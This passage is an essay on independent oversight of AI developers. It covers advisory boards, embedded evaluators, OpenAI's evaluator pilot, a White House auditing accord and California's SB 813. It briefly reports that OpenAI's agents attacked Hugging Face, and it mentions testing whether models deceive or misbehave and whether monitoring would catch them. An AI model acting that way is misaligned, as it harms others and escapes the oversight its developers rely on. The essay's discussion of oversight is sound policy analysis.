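The main argument in favour of voluntary boards is that legislation is slow. The sociologist Isabelle Ferreras points out that even helpful regulation leaves companies enormous latitude until it takes effect, although she uses this to argue for a check on power inside the company. For example, a Senate committee was considering SB 813 in April 2025, the governor signed it in September 2026, and the state has until May 2027 to publish the criteria for evaluators who want to apply. A board could review dozens of new features in that time. But some boards are slow too. Axon's board spent more than a year on Taser drones, and Meta's Oversight Board can take months over a single post.

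Voluntary practice can also give legislators a model. Some American hospitals had committees to review experiments on patients before anyone required them. The US Public Health Service made review a condition of its grants in 1966, but Congress didn't write that requirement into law until 1974, after the public learned that government researchers in Tuskegee had left Black men with syphilis untreated for decades. Yoshino expects something similar in AI, and worries that companies won't create serious oversight bodies until a large crisis forces them to.

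AI developers' safety policies followed a similar path more quickly. Anthropic published the first version of its policy voluntarily in 2023, and other leading developers followed. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, now requires the largest developers to publish such a framework and follow it. But the law leaves much of the content to the companies, so a developer can comply with a weak framework. This is close to what Edelman described, because a company's own document has become part of the legal test for compliance. Voluntary standards are more useful to the public when legislators adopt the strictest version that has worked than when they ask each company to write its own.

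### The proposals of autumn 2026

Most of the recent proposals would let outsiders inspect developers, and few involve advisory boards. The proposals followed the disclosure that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. In September 2026 the leaders of several companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, called for embedded evaluators. These are staff of an outside organisation who work inside a developer, with access to its systems, and report what they find.

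On 18 September the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of organisations that test AI, published an open letter on the terms that evaluators embedded at AI developers would need. *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) lists five conditions. Evaluators should be independent, which rules out both payment that depends on their findings and other significant business with the developer. Developers should bring in several organisations with different expertise and let them disagree publicly. Evaluators should be able to publish their methods and findings, subject only to limited and temporary redactions. They need protection from retaliation, including lawsuits and the loss of funding. They should also have the same access as a senior employee who does similar work, including private conversations with staff.

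These conditions address most of the ways a company can steer a board, and they require much more access than most boards get. The Forum's signatories also describe embedded evaluation as a complement to wider oversight, not a replacement for it.

On 12 September, OpenAI's Sam Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the company's first attempt, a pilot announced on 16 November, is narrower. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations in the pilot seemed free to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. Apollo Research, one of the four, has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee the company hasn't approved. OpenAI replied that no standards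 exist yet for such work, that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

The terms on publication are better. According to Apollo's account of its agreement, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), six Apollo staff will work within OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI can ask them to remove confidential information, but can't ask them to remove a finding because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so. OpenAI's Expert Council has no published right of this kind. Mowshowitz welcomes the pilot and its choice of partners, but says it doesn't meet Altman's promise.

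Evaluators can have conflicts of interest too. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, argues that the Forum's twelve member organisations share people and funders with each other and with the industry. For example, a board member of METR, one of OpenAI's four evaluators, was previously a founding adviser to Transluce, another of the four. Such ties don't prove bias, and NPR credits outside evaluators with raising public awareness of the technology's risks. But evaluators from the same small circle may all overlook the same problem. Bak-Coleman also compares outside evaluators to resident inspectors at nuclear plants. This comparison makes AI evaluators seem more independent than they are, because American nuclear inspectors work for a government regulator and plants can't choose their inspectors.

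| Scheme | Position in early December 2026 | What outsiders do | What binds the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory board | In use at some companies | Judge products and policies | Whatever the company has promised |
| OpenAI's embedded evaluators | Pilot under way | Test models and monitoring from inside | Agreements with four organisations |
| White House accord | Signed in September | Audit internal controls | A voluntary promise |
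| California's SB 813 and AB 1405 | Law | Review AI systems for safety, or audit compliance with state law | Mostly rules for the reviewers; compulsory embedding is only a proposal |

Under the White House accord, the six companies agreed to hire an outside auditor by 31 December 2026, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). By the end of January, they should have minimum internal standards in place and aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. The pledges are still voluntary, and the accord sets no deadline for the auditors to finish.

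California has gone further, though not as far as its announcements might suggest. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) reports that the bill became law on 9 September. Governor of California's *Governor Newsom issues executive order to accelerate independent oversight* (2026) says that it creates a framework for independent verification organisations, private bodies that can assess AI systems for safety. A companion law, AB 1405, creates a state register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence. Neither source mentions a general duty on developers to hire a verification organisation.

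California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), dated 18 September, doesn't create that duty either. It sets deadlines for state agencies and calls for recommendations on changing the law. The options include requiring the largest developers to embed verifiers on site, having outsiders verify the safety documents companies must already file, and requiring a "kill switch" for the most advanced models. The governor's announcement described one option as having third parties write the companies' safety plans, but the order refers only to verifying them. The difference matters because an organisation that wrote a safety plan could hardly judge it independently.

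*Newsom Names AI Experts to Advance 'Kill Switch' and Independent Oversight* (Newsroom America, 2026) names the four experts who advised on these recommendations, all distinguished academics or technology specialists. The announcement describes none of them as someone harmed by an AI system, so a public process can have the same gap as a company's board. BSA, a trade group for software companies, objected that legislators should work out where independent verification is necessary before they regulate the organisations that provide it. BSA's members have an interest in avoiding the cost, but their argument is reasonable for low-risk software, though much less persuasive for a chatbot that talks to suicidal people.

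In *Tying Tech to the Mast*, Nossel (2026) draws on membership of Meta's Oversight Board to assess what effective AI oversight would require. The title refers to Odysseus, whose sailors tied him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. The ropes worked only because the sailors refused to untie him, whereas a company that can rewrite its board's charter can free itself from the board's constraints. On 1 October the Oversight Board published its open letter to AI developers, arguing that AI needs independent oversight but that the design has to be right. The board's members know a lot about design failures, but they also have an interest in the answer because the board would like to advise these companies.

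Pielemeier's *Converging Concerns, Diverging Approaches* (2026) compares four open letters, including the Forum's. In *Pacing the Frontier*, published in July, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help gain time and strengthen oversight. These employees know their companies' safeguards better than most people do, so their request is some evidence against the idea that such safeguards reduce demands for government action. *Trust Needs Evidence*, from October, has 141 signatories and calls for shared international standards for evaluation.

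The fourth letter, *Centering Human Rights in AI Governance*, also came out in October. Its 84 signatories are mostly academics, civil society groups and technical experts from Africa, Asia, Latin America and other regions where most of the world's people live. They call for an inclusive approach based on human rights, and think assessments work better when companies, civil society and technical experts develop the framework together. Pielemeier runs the Global Network Initiative, which co-leads the project behind this letter, so he isn't a neutral judge of it. But he is probably right to be concerned that the four letters had few signatories in common, since the people who design AI tests still work largely apart from those who defend the rights of people affected by AI.

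### What evaluators can measure and what they can't decide

Evaluators could take over much of the technical work that advisory boards do badly. Evaluators can search a model's training records for signs of deception and run thousands of test conversations, which a board that meets quarterly can't do.

Suppose evaluators run 10,000 simulated conversations with a crisis chatbot and find 20 dangerous replies, which means the true rate is probably between about 12 and 31 per 10,000. They then test a stricter version that hands callers to a human at the first sign of danger, and find five. But the helpline has too few volunteers, so 300 callers a night now wait more than an hour. The evaluators can measure dangerous replies and waiting times, and perhaps estimate how many callers give up, but they can't tell from those numbers which risk callers should have to accept. The people who would be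 hurt by a bad reply are not the same people who would hang up while waiting, and neither group has agreed to bear the risk for the other.

A survey of callers' preferences would help, and a good board would want one. But if 80 percent preferred the faster service, someone would still have to decide how much extra danger the other 20 percent should face. Technical skill doesn't give evaluators any special authority over that decision, and neither does the developer's ownership of the chatbot. A board with former callers, clinicians and a lawyer is better suited to weigh it, provided it publishes its reasons.

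Evaluators also make value judgements when they choose what to measure. OpenAI's first assessments focus on whether models misbehave during training and inside the company, and whether its safeguards would catch them. These questions matter, but the answers won't show what happens to a lonely teenager who talks to ChatGPT every night. Evaluators can study such cases when asked. The Forum's letter cites a mental health evaluation by Transluce as an early use of its standard for independent testing. A board that includes affected people could help choose the next subject.

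The Forum already wants evaluators to have prompt and unfiltered communication with a company's directors and "other privileged oversight bodies". An advisory board could be one of those bodies. The developer would then no longer control what its board learns about the tests, and an evaluator could explain an awkward result to the members in person. That might have helped the West Midlands committee notice that the precision of the model it was reviewing had fallen.
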